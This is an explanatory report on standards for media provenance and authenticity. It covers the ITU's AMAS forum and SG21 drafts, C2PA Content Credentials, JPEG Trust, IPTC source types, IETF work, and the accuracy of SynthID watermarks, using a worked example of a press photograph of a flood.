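# AMAS, ITU-T Study Group 16 and the standards for media provenance: C2PA, JPEG Trust, IPTC, the IETF and watermarking

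## What AMAS and the ITU study group do

Standards for media provenance are technical rules that let people check where an image, video or sound recording came from, how it changed along the way, and whether AI made it. Many organisations write these standards, and two groups connected with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, are involved. The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS) is a forum that surveys other bodies' standards and can point companies to them, but does not write its own. Study Group 21 (SG21) is a committee that writes standards companies can build products to. In 2025 it took over the multimedia work of the older Study Group 16 (SG16).

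### Provenance, integrity and truth

Checking a piece of media can mean three things. *Provenance* is where the content came from and what has happened to it since. *Integrity* is whether anyone has changed it since a given moment. *Truth* is whether what it shows happened. Media can pass one of these checks and fail another. If a photographer stages a street fight with actors and the camera signs the picture, the provenance is correct and the picture is unaltered, but it still misleads viewers. When a bystander's video of a real fight passes through four messaging apps, it loses the record of its origin and each app recompresses it, even though the fight did happen.

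*Draft 3 of HSTP-MMAuth* (Sodagar, 2026), an SG21 paper, draws a similar distinction, using two definitions from a draft ISO/IEC vocabulary. Media *authentication* means showing an asset to be "true, genuine, or valid according to its producer". Media *authenticity* means that the content is trustworthy and "accurately represents the claimed information or events". Signing schemes can show that an asset is valid "according to its producer", but they cannot establish authenticity, because a calculation on a file gives no access to the event.

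Six technical terms recur in this subject. A *hash* is a short number that a program computes from a file. In practice, changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash. To make a *digital signature*, the signer combines the hash with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by a party that others trust, that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation.

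*Metadata* is information that accompanies the picture or sound, such as the date or the camera model. A provenance record is one kind of metadata. A *watermark* is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, which a matching detector can read. A *fingerprint* is a compact description of how the content looks or sounds. Its maker adds nothing to the content and stores the fingerprint in a database, so that a slightly altered copy can still be matched to it.

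### A forum that maps and advises

The ITU held a workshop on deepfake detection, AI watermarking and multimedia authenticity on 31 May 2024, during its AI for Good Global Summit. The decision to set up AMAS was a key outcome of that day, according to AMAS's web page, ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*. The ITU convenes the forum under the World Standards Cooperation, its partnership with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

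ITU's *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* divide the work into three pillars. The technical pillar maps existing standards and looks for gaps. The communication pillar spreads knowledge of them among governments, industry and academia. The policy pillar gives governments a place to discuss how their laws and the standards fit together. Six organisations supply the management:

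- the ITU, ISO and IEC;
- the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that writes a format for signed provenance records;
- the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols;
- JPEG, the committee behind the image format.

Their representatives elect a chair and at least three vice-chairs for two-year terms.

These terms give AMAS no power to approve a standard and no procedure for drafting, voting on or publishing one. Participants work by consensus, and a meeting may decide on "any action needed to advise on any work item". The technical pillar may send feedback to a standard's developers, recommend that two bodies cooperate, and cross-reference existing work. If C2PA and JPEG disagreed about how a file should carry a signature, AMAS could urge them to settle it, but either could decline.

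The forum has little power, but it has some use because it brings together people who write overlapping standards. This also means that they are surveying their own work. The technical pillar's co-leads are Leonard Rosenthol, who works for Adobe, a founding member of C2PA, and Touradj Ebrahimi, a professor at the Swiss university EPFL who chairs the JPEG committee. Few people know the field better, but readers of their map should keep these affiliations in mind.

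### The July 2025 map and its faults

AMAS launched its first two papers on 11 July 2025, according to a press release in EEJournal (2025). One is a guide for policymakers, with a matrix for deciding what to regulate, whether by voluntary or mandatory means, and with how much effort. The other is the technical map, whose full text is available in the Japanese Standards Association's bilingual *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*.

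The map has 34 numbered entries, each with a short summary and a publication status, and all but two with a link. AMAS sorted them into five categories:

- content provenance;
- trust and authenticity;
- asset identifiers, meaning codes that name a piece of content;
- rights declarations, including ways to opt out of AI training;
- watermarking.

An entry can fall into several categories, and the three that fit none are listed under "other". JPEG Trust Part 1, a framework for judging media against a user's own conditions, is the only entry in all five categories. Twelve of the 34 entries were unfinished in July 2025, with nine in progress and three only begun.

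AMAS has since revised the technical paper. Its chair, Alessandra Sala, announced the update in July 2026 in *Building trust in AI-generated media*, together with a new policy paper on how different regions are legislating for generative AI. The entries, gaps and faults described here are from the 2025 edition, and the update may have fixed some of them.

The first edition is useful as a list of names and links. Someone who had heard only of C2PA would learn that ISO was turning the same Content Credentials format into an international standard, and that the ITU had drafts of its own. It is much weaker as a guide to choosing between standards, as the watermarking entries show. Six consecutive entries (3.19 to 3.24) end with the same sentence about content being easy to identify and retrieve. Their summaries also follow one template, in which the standard helps people create and maintain "files"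 of some kind. For the watermarking guideline these are "watermark files", an odd phrase for a signal embedded in the picture.

One of the six is a 2012 review article on watermarking medical images, not a standard, but the map credits it to the US National Institutes of Health as if that body had issued a specification. Another is a draft from the engineering association IEEE on how to test whether watermarks survive damage. It could be among the most valuable items on the list, since buyers could use a common test to compare competing watermarks. The template summary omits which kinds of damage the test covers.

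The AMAS map has no entry for SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of invisible watermarks. The map covers standards and SynthID is a proprietary product, but that only partly justifies the omission, because AMAS also included entries that are not formal standards. These were a reputation framework that Google's Chrome team had put in an online document and an AI opt-out file format from the company Spawning. Readers who want to know how AI companies mark their output therefore miss an important part of the answer.

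The discussion of gaps is thin too. AMAS set out to find where new standards were needed, and its terms of reference also call for an analysis of how ready and how widely adopted the existing ones are. The entries give publication status but no adoption figures. The closing page calls for harmonising overlapping standards and for frameworks that work together across industries. It also lists decentralised technology for managing provenance and new watermarking techniques for synthetic media as emerging areas. These directions are reasonable but too general to start a project from, and the map doesn't show which standards overlap or where they conflict.

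Some smaller errors suggest haste. The chart of standards has "H.273" where it should have H.274, and the annex leaves the row for one identifier code blank, though the chart lists that code under identifiers. The ITU's later summary, *AI Standards for Global Impact*, puts the number of standards at "over 35".

The ITU, ISO and IEC secretariats prepared the map, and they state clearly in a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, that the paper has not gone through any formal approval process, and that nobody should treat it as an official standard or an endorsement. It would therefore be wrong for a regulator to cite it as "the ITU standard on deepfakes".

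### From SG16 to SG21

Formal standards come from the ITU's study groups. According to the ITU, the assembly that governs its standardisation work merged SG16 with Study Group 9, which dealt with cable television, in 2024. The merger created SG21 for the 2025–2028 study period. Documents that credit SG16 with current authenticity work are using the old name.

SG21 produces *Recommendations* and *technical papers*. A Recommendation is an ITU standard, voluntary unless a government writes it into law. It goes through a formal approval procedure, and in the faster version the study group first gives its "consent" to the finished draft. A technical paper needs only the group's agreement. It offers explanation and advice, and products cannot conform to it as they can to a standard. Four SG21 texts deal directly with authenticity.

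| Text | Subject | Kind | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.274, version 4 | Messages inside coded video, including signatures | Recommendation | Final, dated January 2026 |
| H.MMAuth | Signing a media stream | Draft Recommendation | Under study |
| H.VADS | Criteria for judging services that detect fake video | Draft Recommendation | No consent as of July 2026 |
| HSTP-MMAuth | Workflows for authenticating media from camera to viewer | Technical paper | SG21 agreed it in July 2026 |

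### Signing the stream

H.MMAuth tackles the basic problem of letting a viewer confirm that a video really comes from the government, company or news organisation that claims it. The summary in ITU's *Framework for authentication of multimedia content* (2024) describes a procedure with four steps:

1. The encoder, which compresses the media for sending, computes a hash over a specified range of bytes in the stream.
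2. It signs that hash with the creator's private key.
3. The receiver obtains the creator's public key from a trusted independent source, such as a third-party trust centre. A certificate in the ITU's X.509 format, the kind that also secures websites, ties the key to the creator.
4. The receiver's decoder computes the hash again from the bytes that arrived and checks it against the signature.

The third step matters most because if the stream itself supplied the key, a forger could replace the video, sign the new one with a fresh key and include that key, and the check would succeed. Getting the key from an outside source prevents this, but the check then depends on who runs that source and whose certificates it accepts, and the summary doesn't specify either.

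Because the scheme relies on exact bytes, re-encoding a video invalidates its signature, even if the video looks the same to a viewer. Video platforms routinely re-encode uploads, so the scheme suits channels that deliver a stream just as the creator sent it. Elsewhere, the platform would have to sign the video again, and the viewer would be trusting the platform.

Work on H.MMAuth has been slow. It entered the ITU's work programme in June 2024 with support from Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute. Two Turkish companies, the software firm Saattek and the telecom operator Türk Telekom, submitted *Proposal to update H.MMAuth* (ITU, 2026) in June 2026. The study group revised the draft in July, but it was still "under study" in September.

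H.274 defines supplemental enhancement information messages, which are notes that an encoder puts inside the coded video next to the compressed pictures. These messages can carry signatures. The study group consented to the fourth edition on 17 October 2025, according to ITU's *Versatile supplemental enhancement information messages for coded video bitstreams*, and ISO and IEC publish a twin text. The new edition adds fifteen messages and extends three others (ITU, 2026). Three of the new messages let an encoder sign flexible chunks of the stream, so that a receiver can check a live programme piece by piece. Nokia, which contributed to the standard, presents this as a way for creators to prove that their video is authentic.

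Because the messages are part of the coded video, they can survive a change of container format, which may strip metadata stored in the container. They do not survive re-encoding unless someone adds them again. A player can also show the video without reading them, so viewers will notice nothing until the makers of players and televisions choose to check signatures and display the result, which H.274 does not require.

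### From camera to viewer: HSTP-MMAuth

A signature made at the camera rarely reaches the viewer intact, because editors cut the footage, broadcasters add subtitles and streaming services insert advertisements. HSTP-MMAuth describes how authentication could survive these changes. The details here come from Draft 3, which SG21's video coding experts issued in spring 2026.

Sodagar, who works for Dolby and edits the paper, divides the job among three functions. An *authentication author* creates, updates and signs the provenance record. An *authentication verifier* checks the record on the receiving end. A *certificate infrastructure* supplies both with keys, certificates and trusted timestamps. The paper then describes how these functions work in four workflows.

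In streaming, a service sends video in short segments, and each stretch of time carries its own authentication data, so the player can start checking before the programme ends. If some of the data arrives late, the player may sensibly show the segment as not yet verified rather than as failed. Advertisements are harder to handle. An inserted advertisement can carry its own record and leave the main programme's record unchanged. Where the insertion would break verification of the programme, the service can either write a new record for the combined content or remove the signal that a record exists, to avoid confusing the player. The second option is convenient but rather worrying, because a viewer would see no provenance information, just as with a video that nobody ever signed.

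In the file workflow, the record can be stored in the file, in a companion file or with an outside service. Someone may check an archive copy decades later, so the paper stresses timestamps, certificate status and the long-term availability of provenance information.

The broadcast workflow resembles the streaming one but assumes that nobody alters the programme during transmission and that the receiver has an internet connection to fetch keys. An older television with only an aerial could not perform the check.

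*Proposed updates to technical report on Multimedia authentication* (2026), from the technology company InterDigital, introduced cross-authentication, which authenticates the video, sound and subtitles as a set. If someone combined a genuine video of a minister with a genuine soundtrack from another speech, each part would pass its own check, but the combination would be false. A signature over the whole package would expose the swap.

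The paper leaves others to define the cryptographic algorithms, the policy for certificate authorities, the file format and the syntax for the provenance record, and it refers to C2PA's format as one possible syntax. The original plan, in ITU's *Multimedia authentication framework, workflows and procedures* (2025), also included real-time communication. Draft 3 has no workflow for it, so it does not cover video calls, where an impostor can do damage within minutes.

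### Detection, and what SG21 approved in 2026

H.VADS would set out requirements, metrics and methods for assessing services that detect manipulated video, so that a newsroom could compare two of them on the same terms. These services look for traces of manipulation in the content, and they can be wrong. Unlike signing, however, they don't depend on the cooperation of whoever made the video, which a forger wouldn't give.

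China Telecom, Zhejiang Lab and Zhejiang University first proposed a related idea to Study Group 17 (SG17), the ITU's security group, in August 2024 in ITU's *Proposal for new work item X.VADSreqs "Requirements of video authenticity detection services"* (2024). They brought H.VADS to SG21 in January 2025. It has made little visible progress since. H.VADS is not among the texts that SG21's working party on media authenticity approved in May 2026 (ITU, 2026), nor is it on the July list of drafts that the responsible team had updated, though SG21 has not formally dropped it.

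At its July 2026 meeting, SG21 consented to 46 texts, on subjects as varied as vehicle voice assistants and cultural heritage in virtual reality, according to ITU (2026). H.MMAuth and H.VADS were not among them. On authenticity, the group agreed HSTP-MMAuth and a technical report on using AI against misinformation, neither of which is a standard. It also began a draft on trustworthy multimedia in public digital services, which Brazilian experts will edit.

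The way SG21 organises the work may be part of the explanation. In January 2025 it created a temporary group to prepare a new "Question" (the ITU's term for a standing topic with its own team) on the authenticity of coded multimedia, according to ITU's *SG21 ad hoc group on coded multimedia authenticity (AHG-MMA) Terms of reference* (2025). The July 2026 structure has no such Question. The video coding team handles H.274 and HSTP-MMAuth, and a team on intelligent visual systems has H.VADS. H.MMAuth belongs to a third team, which also covers the metaverse and does not report to the working party with "media authenticity" in its name.

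None of the four SG21 texts specifies a watermark. The ITU's guideline on watermarking, X.ig-dw, comes from SG17 and covers implementing watermarks in images and video. The AMAS map lists the guideline's 2024 status as "published, but temporary" and links to a meeting document.

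## Signed records and metadata: C2PA, JPEG Trust, IPTC and the IETF

A stream signature such as H.MMAuth's can show who sent a video, but not how it was made or edited. C2PA's Content Credentials add that history, signed together with the file. JPEG Trust uses nearly the same records and adds a way to judge them. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, supplies some of the vocabulary, and the IETF supplies several of the underlying formats.

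A press photograph can show how these standards work together. A photographer takes a picture of a flooded high street with a camera that signs its images. A newspaper's picture desk crops out a parked van at the left edge, and the paper publishes the cropped picture.

### How the camera signs the photograph

When the photographer presses the shutter, software in the camera builds a *manifest*. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification divides it into these parts:

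- *Assertions* are separate statements about the file. The camera might write one about its model, one containing a thumbnail, and one recording the action `c2pa.created` with the time.
- The *hard binding* is an assertion that holds a hash of the file. A standard manifest has exactly one.
- The *claim* lists the assertions, with a hash of each.
- The *claim signature* is a digital signature on the claim, which the camera makes with its private key.

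The camera then embeds the manifest in the image file using JUMBF, a container format that the JPEG committee designed. The hard binding has to skip the manifest's bytes, because a hash cannot cover the record that contains it.

This nesting exposes tampering. If a forger paints out a stranded car, the picture no longer matches the hard binding. The forger could write a new hard binding, but the claim contains a hash of the old one. Changing the claim to match breaks the signature, and only the camera's key can make a new one.

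### What the crop adds

The picture desk opens the photograph in an editing program that supports C2PA and crops it. The program keeps the camera's manifest and writes a second one. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) requires this manifest to begin with the action `c2pa.opened` and name the original photograph as its *ingredient*, with the relationship `parentOf`. The action `c2pa.cropped` comes next. The program computes a new hard binding from the cropped picture and signs the manifest with its own key. The new manifest is the *active manifest*, the last in the file and the one whose hash a checking tool can compare with the picture.

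The published file no longer contains the original pixels, so nobody can use it to recompute the camera's hash. Under C2PA, the editing program instead checks the original when opening it and records the result in the new manifest. A reader can still confirm that the camera signed the first manifest, but has to trust the picture desk's software to know that the cropped picture came from that original. If the camera included a thumbnail, the reader can at least compare it with the published picture by eye.

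Unrecorded edits are harder to handle. If the photographer had first darkened the sky in an app that doesn't support C2PA, the camera's hard binding would fail when the picture desk opened the file. C2PA discusses a similar case, an unrecorded crop, and argues that the picture "can still be trusted based on the signer of the active Content Credential", because that signer implicitly vouches for the earlier change. This seems generous to signers who simply endorse earlier work, since the picture desk may not know what the photographer changed. JPEG Trust is stricter and treats unrecorded modifications the same way as an invalid or unverifiable history.

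### What a checking tool tests, and what the result proves

An older version of C2PA's *Content Credentials* sets out the checks in this order:

1. Find the active manifest and its claim.
2. Check the signature on the claim.
3. Check the time-stamp, which is independent evidence of when the signer signed.
4. Check whether the issuer has revoked the signer's certificate.
5. Check each assertion, including its hash, against the claim.
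6. Check the integrity of the ingredients' manifests, and of any ingredients they have in turn.
7. Hash the picture itself and compare the result with the hard binding.

For the flood photograph, step 6 covers the camera's manifest and step 7 covers the cropped picture.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes two successful results. *Valid* means that the record and the picture are intact, and *Trusted* means that they are intact and the signer is on C2PA's trust list. Somebody who signs a fake picture of a flood with a certificate from an unknown issuer could get *Valid* but not *Trusted*, so a website that shows the same badge for both would mislead its readers.

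A valid result proves that the picture and its record have not changed since the last signature, and that the holder of a particular key made that signature. It does not prove that the event was real, because the camera would also sign a photograph of a good print of an AI-generated image of a flood. It also doesn't show that the picture's history is complete. The core specification does not identify the photographer, because the signing key belongs to the camera or the editing program.

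*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short summary of a technical security study, is more pessimistic than C2PA's own guidance and advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. A newspaper can still use a valid credential as a lead, but it would need to call the photographer and check the location as it would for any other picture.

### The same photograph under JPEG Trust

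C2PA deliberately avoids judging whether a file's history is good or bad. JPEG Trust adds that judgement, using rules the user chooses. The draft second edition of Part 1 (ISO, 2025) describes three stages.

First, a tool extracts *trust indicators*, which are facts about the file drawn from the picture itself, its ordinary metadata and its signed record. An indicator might be an AI detector's score or whether the hard binding matched. The absence of any signed record is also an indicator.

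The tool then applies a *trust profile*, a list of formulas with a sentence to print for each possible answer. Governments, platforms and individual users can write profiles. Finally, the tool produces a *trust report* with the answers and, if the profile specifies it, an overall yes or no, a score from 0 to 1, or a label. Someone can also sign the report and add it to the file in another manifest.

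Suppose a news site accepts cropped photographs from signers it knows, while a photography contest accepts only uncropped frames. Their profiles could use tests like the samples in the draft:

| Test | Flood photograph | News site requires | Contest requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the picture match its hard binding? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did a camera capture the original? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the certificate's issuer on the user's own list? | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
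| Did anyone crop, resize or rotate it? | Yes | Not tested | No |
| **Verdict** | | **Compliant** | **Not compliant** |

Both verdicts are correct, because the site and the contest want different things from the same picture.

A profile's results depend on its formulas, though, and some of the sample formulas in the draft are poor. One classifies a picture as coming from "inside of China" if its latitude is between 20 and 50 degrees north and its longitude between 80 and 120 degrees east. That rectangle includes Hanoi and Ulaanbaatar but leaves out Shanghai. Another is meant to detect changes made to a picture after its creation, but it looks for a field named "manifest" when the actual name is "manifests", so it can report an edited picture as unmodified.

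A third problem, the order of manifests, would affect the contest directly. The draft keeps manifests in the order they appear in the file, with a note that the first in the list will be the active one. In C2PA's format, the active manifest is the last. A tool that followed the file order would therefore run the crop test on the camera's manifest, find no crop and let the flood photograph into the contest, while a tool that followed the note would reject it. The final second edition may have fixed these faults, but they show how two tools using the same profile could disagree.

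### What the two formats share, and their current status

According to an annex to the draft, JPEG Trust and Content Credentials use the same building blocks, hashes and signature methods. The building blocks are interchangeable unless the draft specifies otherwise. Much of the apparent difference is in the names. A "trust manifest" is a C2PA manifest, and a "trust record" is C2PA's "manifest store", the collection of all a file's manifests. The camera therefore doesn't need to sign the flood photograph again for JPEG Trust.

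The annex lists two differences, both compatible with C2PA. JPEG Trust adds the *trust declaration*, an optional first manifest that a tool can write only when it creates the file. It contains one hard binding and one action, which gives the time of creation and the kind of source. JPEG Trust also includes instructions for embedding records in more JPEG formats, including JPEG 2000. Elsewhere, the draft also goes beyond C2PA by adding profiles, reports and a way to declare rights in a picture.

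The formats are also updated at different rates. The draft follows C2PA version 2.1, from September 2024, but C2PA had reached version 2.4 by July 2026.

C2PA's text is also going through ISO as ISO 22144. JPEG Trust is ISO/IEC 21617, and some web pages swap the two numbers. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, a notice from an association of information scientists, describes a fast-track process in which a positive vote leads straight to publication. The fast track seems to have failed, because ISO's *Authenticity of Information* listing had the text at the Draft International Standard stage, but *Authenticity of information* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, lists it as a committee draft, one stage earlier. C2PA's July 2026 guide calls the specification an international standard, although the public listings show only drafts.

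Pinheiro (2026), in *JPEG Column*, reported that the JPEG committee had completed the second edition of JPEG Trust Part 1 in July. Normservis, a standards shop, lists its issue date as 26 August (*ISO/IEC 21617-1-ed.2.0*, 2026). The committee is also considering restructuring the standard to separate the core framework from rights, watermarking and detection.

| Text | Subject | Latest status found |
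|---|---|---|
| C2PA Content Credentials | Signed provenance records | Version 2.4 |
| ISO 22144 | The C2PA text as an ISO standard | Committee draft |
| JPEG Trust Part 1 | Core framework | Second edition, August 2026 |
| JPEG Trust Part 2 | Trust profiles and reports | Final draft, July 2026 |
| JPEG Trust Part 3 | Watermarking | Draft International Standard, July 2026 |
| JPEG Trust Part 4 | Reference software | Draft International Standard, July 2026 |

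### IPTC's captions and source types

IPTC, the International Press Telecommunications Council, defines metadata fields that newsrooms use to describe pictures. The fields include the location, the people shown, the creator and the copyright notice. For the flood photograph, the picture desk might enter the town's name and the photographer's credit.

Anyone with an ordinary metadata editor can change these fields. C2PA therefore lets a signer copy them into a signed assertion, but does not require it. Since version 2.2, C2PA has also allowed the hard binding to skip the parts of a file that hold traditional metadata. This lets a newsroom add captions after signing, but someone could also change the town in an unsigned field without invalidating the credential. A checking tool should show which captions the signature covers.

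IPTC also maintains a vocabulary of *digital source types*, which C2PA reuses to record how content came about. The camera would mark the flood photograph as `digitalCapture`. For other kinds of source, C2PA's guide gives these values:

- `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that a trained model made the whole work, without existing media as its main input.
- `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that someone used generative AI to add to, correct or enhance a work.
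- `compositeSynthetic` means a mixture with at least one AI-generated element.
- `humanEdits` identifies changes by a person.

If the picture desk had used generative AI to replace the van with empty pavement, its program should have recorded an AI source type for that edit. The signer declares these codes, so a dishonest signer can enter a false one.

Even honest signers can cause confusion. In one example from the same guide, an AI tool enhances an existing picture, and the enhancement gets the value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. According to the guide's table, that value is only for works made entirely by a model. The value may be meant to describe only what the tool added, but a website that only searched for it could label a real flood photograph as AI-made because someone had sharpened it with an AI tool.

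The JPEG Trust draft misspells IPTC's composite value as `compositedWithtrainedAlgorithmicMedia`, with a small "t" in "trained". Its sample test for AI searches for `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, which, according to a comment, should catch both whole and composite works. But IPTC's correct spelling has a capital "T", so a case-sensitive search would miss correctly labelled composites. The trust report for an AI-edited photograph would then include the statement that it "was not produced by generative AI".

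### Three separate kinds of IETF work

C2PA uses IETF formats because it prefers established technology to new inventions (C2PA, 2025). Its certificates follow the IETF's rules for using X.509 on the internet, and its time-stamps follow another IETF protocol. It writes much of its data in CBOR, a compact binary format, and its signatures in COSE, a companion format. Developers can therefore build on software that engineers have tested for years. The IETF formats cover only how to encode and sign a statement about the flood, and C2PA defines what the statement contains.

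SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF working group concerned with keeping a public record of signed statements. The design grew out of the need to track software components. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a *transparency service*. If the statement meets the service's policy, the service adds it to a log that accepts new entries but can't otherwise be changed without detection, and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the statement and the receipt can later confirm that the service logged the statement.

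The newspaper could log its manifest for the flood photograph in this way. If it later issued a different manifest for the same picture and logged that too, auditors could find both. The log would show that the newspaper made both statements, but not which was true. C2PA does not depend on such a log, so SCITT would be an addition to Content Credentials.

AIPREF, the IETF's AI Preferences working group, is developing a common vocabulary for preferences about how AI companies use content, such as a refusal to allow training. It is also developing ways to attach those preferences to content on the web, including through robots.txt, the file in which websites already give instructions to automated visitors. A newspaper could use AIPREF to object to AI training on its flood photograph, but the objection would not record who took the picture or whether AI made it.

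The subjects are easy to confuse because a signed record can carry both kinds of information. In January 2026, after an EU consultation referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions", C2PA clarified that its specification has no standard assertion for text and data mining. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which writes extensions to C2PA's format, does have one. Rights holders can use it to mark AI training as allowed, not allowed or allowed under conditions. The signature shows who stated the preference, but AI companies decide whether to respect it.

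### How far the formats work together

The standards agree most on file structure. A JPEG Trust tool can read the flood photograph's C2PA manifests, and the camera, the editing program and the checking tool can come from different companies. Differences between versions make the tools less compatible. Under version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a checking tool needs to support only one version. If it finds a construct it doesn't support, it may ignore that construct or treat the whole manifest as having unknown provenance, so two tools could both follow the rules and show readers different results.

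C2PA has run a conformance programme since June 2025 to test whether products follow the specification. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. By comparison, more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications in February, according to C2PA. C2PA warns that products outside the programme may not always work with others, so a newspaper buying editing software should test it with its own cameras and website.

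Both formats use IPTC's source types to describe AI content, but this shared vocabulary is less reliable than their shared structure. The misspelling and the sharpening example show how software can read a correct record and still give the wrong answer.

The formats do not share a verdict, and a universal one would be a mistake, because the news site and the contest have good reasons to disagree about a crop. The formats could share profiles instead, so that every newspaper using a given profile applied the same tests. JPEG (2025) describes Part 2 as adding profiles for various uses. Part 4's reference software and its planned test data could help different tools calculate the same answer from the same profile.

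### One common format or several

With a common format, a camera maker would need to build only one signing system, a newsroom would need only one checking tool, and readers would have only one icon to learn. If the flood photograph carried signed histories in two formats and only one mentioned the crop, a website would have to decide which to believe. C2PA's format can already hold custom assertions, so a group with special needs can often extend it instead of creating a new one.

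The news industry seems to be choosing this route. *Content provenance grows up*, a post on the trade blog Kaptur, reports that the chair of IPTC's media provenance committee described a draft statement for the music, entertainment, advertising and news industries at an IPTC summit in Toronto in April 2026. Its central position was that C2PA is not enough on its own and that tools must also support CAWG's extensions. The industries were asking for more information inside the common format rather than a replacement for it.

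Supporters of several formats can argue that relying on one is risky, because a serious flaw in C2PA would affect every camera, newspaper and platform that used it. The security study's warning makes that risk hard to dismiss. Different media also have different needs. A broadcaster may prefer signatures inside the coded video, as in H.274, because they survive a change of container. C2PA now supports live video too, which weakens the technical case for a separate format there, but the broadcaster may already have equipment built around the video standard.

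The case for a single record format is stronger for still photographs. JPEG Trust lets users apply different trust rules without requiring a second signature from the camera. Separate formats make more sense where a C2PA record cannot travel with the media or would need equipment that receivers lack. Even with a common format, versions can differ: a JPEG Trust tool built to C2PA 2.1 may have to process a photograph signed under 2.4.

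## Invisible watermarks such as SynthID, and how well marks survive

A C2PA manifest is stored in the file next to the picture, so software can drop it without changing a pixel. A screenshot leaves the manifest behind because it saves what is on the screen as a new file. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is in the pixels themselves, but it holds much less information.

Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a picture of a flooded high street. If the generator uses Google DeepMind's SynthID, the picture will contain a hidden mark from the start.

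### How the encoder and the detector work

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the two neural networks that make up the image version of SynthID. The *encoder* makes small changes to the pixels of a finished picture. The *detector* gives any picture a score, which is higher the more likely the picture is to have the mark. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator, including those of other companies.

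Engineers train the encoder and detector together. The encoder marks a picture, and a program alters it at random, for instance by cropping or compressing it. The detector then scores the result, along with altered pictures that have no mark. Training penalises missed marks and false alarms, and limits how different the marked picture may look from the original.

The detector then needs a cut-off score. Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing each new picture with a large set of unmarked pictures:

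p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + total number of unmarked pictures)

If 4 out of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the flood picture, p is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005. A service that reports a watermark whenever p is 0.001 or less has a false alarm rate of at most one in 1,000, but only if the pictures people upload resemble those in the comparison set. A service can also run the same test against marked pictures and decline to answer when the evidence is unclear.

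### What a stronger mark costs

Larger changes to the pixels make a mark easier to detect after damage, but also easier to see. StegaStamp, an older watermark in Google's comparison, survived added noise every time, but human raters noticed more flaws in its pictures than in those from any other method. Logos and nearly uniform images are especially hard to watermark because they have little detail to hide a mark in.

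A watermark can also carry a message, called the *payload*, which might identify the company that made the picture. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits. A longer payload is harder to recover from a damaged picture. With each type of damage at its most severe, the detector read 98.07% of bits correctly. If the errors were independent, all 136 bits would be correct only about 7% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the worst-damaged pictures, but designers still need to use some of the bits for error correction.

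Lowering the cut-off score catches more damaged marks but causes more false alarms. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% means 1,000 wrong results for every million unmarked pictures.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 images with 30 everyday changes, such as rotation, compression and photo filters, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It detected 99.98% of marks when the strength of each change was random, and 99.72% when every change was at its most severe. WAM, a method from Meta and the next best overall, detected 90.62% and 83.37%. The gap was widest for severe combinations of changes, where SynthID-O detected 98.06% and WAM 55.96%. Google's own researchers ran these tests, which used the partner version and covered everyday changes rather than attacks.

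Text watermarking slightly shifts which words a model chooses. A short passage gives the detector few words to analyze, so text marks are generally less reliable than image marks.

### SynthID in late 2026

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public on 7 October 2026, as Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). By then, Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, along with 240,000 years of audio (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). In May, the totals had been about 100 billion and 60,000 years (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). These figures count marks applied when content is created and don't measure how many survive.

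The detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". Google's list of partners in July also included the voice company ElevenLabs, according to Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. Having one website for several companies is an improvement because Gemini could previously detect only Google's marks and OpenAI's website only OpenAI's, as Simons (2026) points out in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*.

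Google has not released SynthID's production encoder or detector, and the documents that Rijo examined give no accuracy rates for the website. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and the terms ban bulk checks by software. Outside researchers can therefore test individual pictures, but they would struggle to check the thousands needed to measure error rates properly.

OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, while continuing to attach C2PA manifests. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that each method makes up for a weakness in the other. C2PA gives detailed information about how a picture was made, but uploads, format changes and screenshots can remove it. SynthID gives less detail but is more likely to survive these changes. OpenAI also began watermarking text in the EU in October,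 to comply with the AI Act.

### What "not detected" means

A positive result from Google's detector means that a participating company's AI probably made or edited the file, but does not show which of the two it did. A real flood photograph could therefore test positive because someone used AI to remove a parked van.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 images, 3,000 of them made by AI. Only 1,800 of the AI images have a watermark that the detector can recognise, and it finds 90% of those, with no false alarms. Of the 8,380 images it doesn't flag, 1,380 are AI-made.

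| | Detected | Not detected |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made, with a recognised mark | 1,620 | 180 |
| AI-made, without one | 0 | 1,200 |
| Not AI-made | 0 | 7,000 |
| **Total** | **1,620** | **8,380** |

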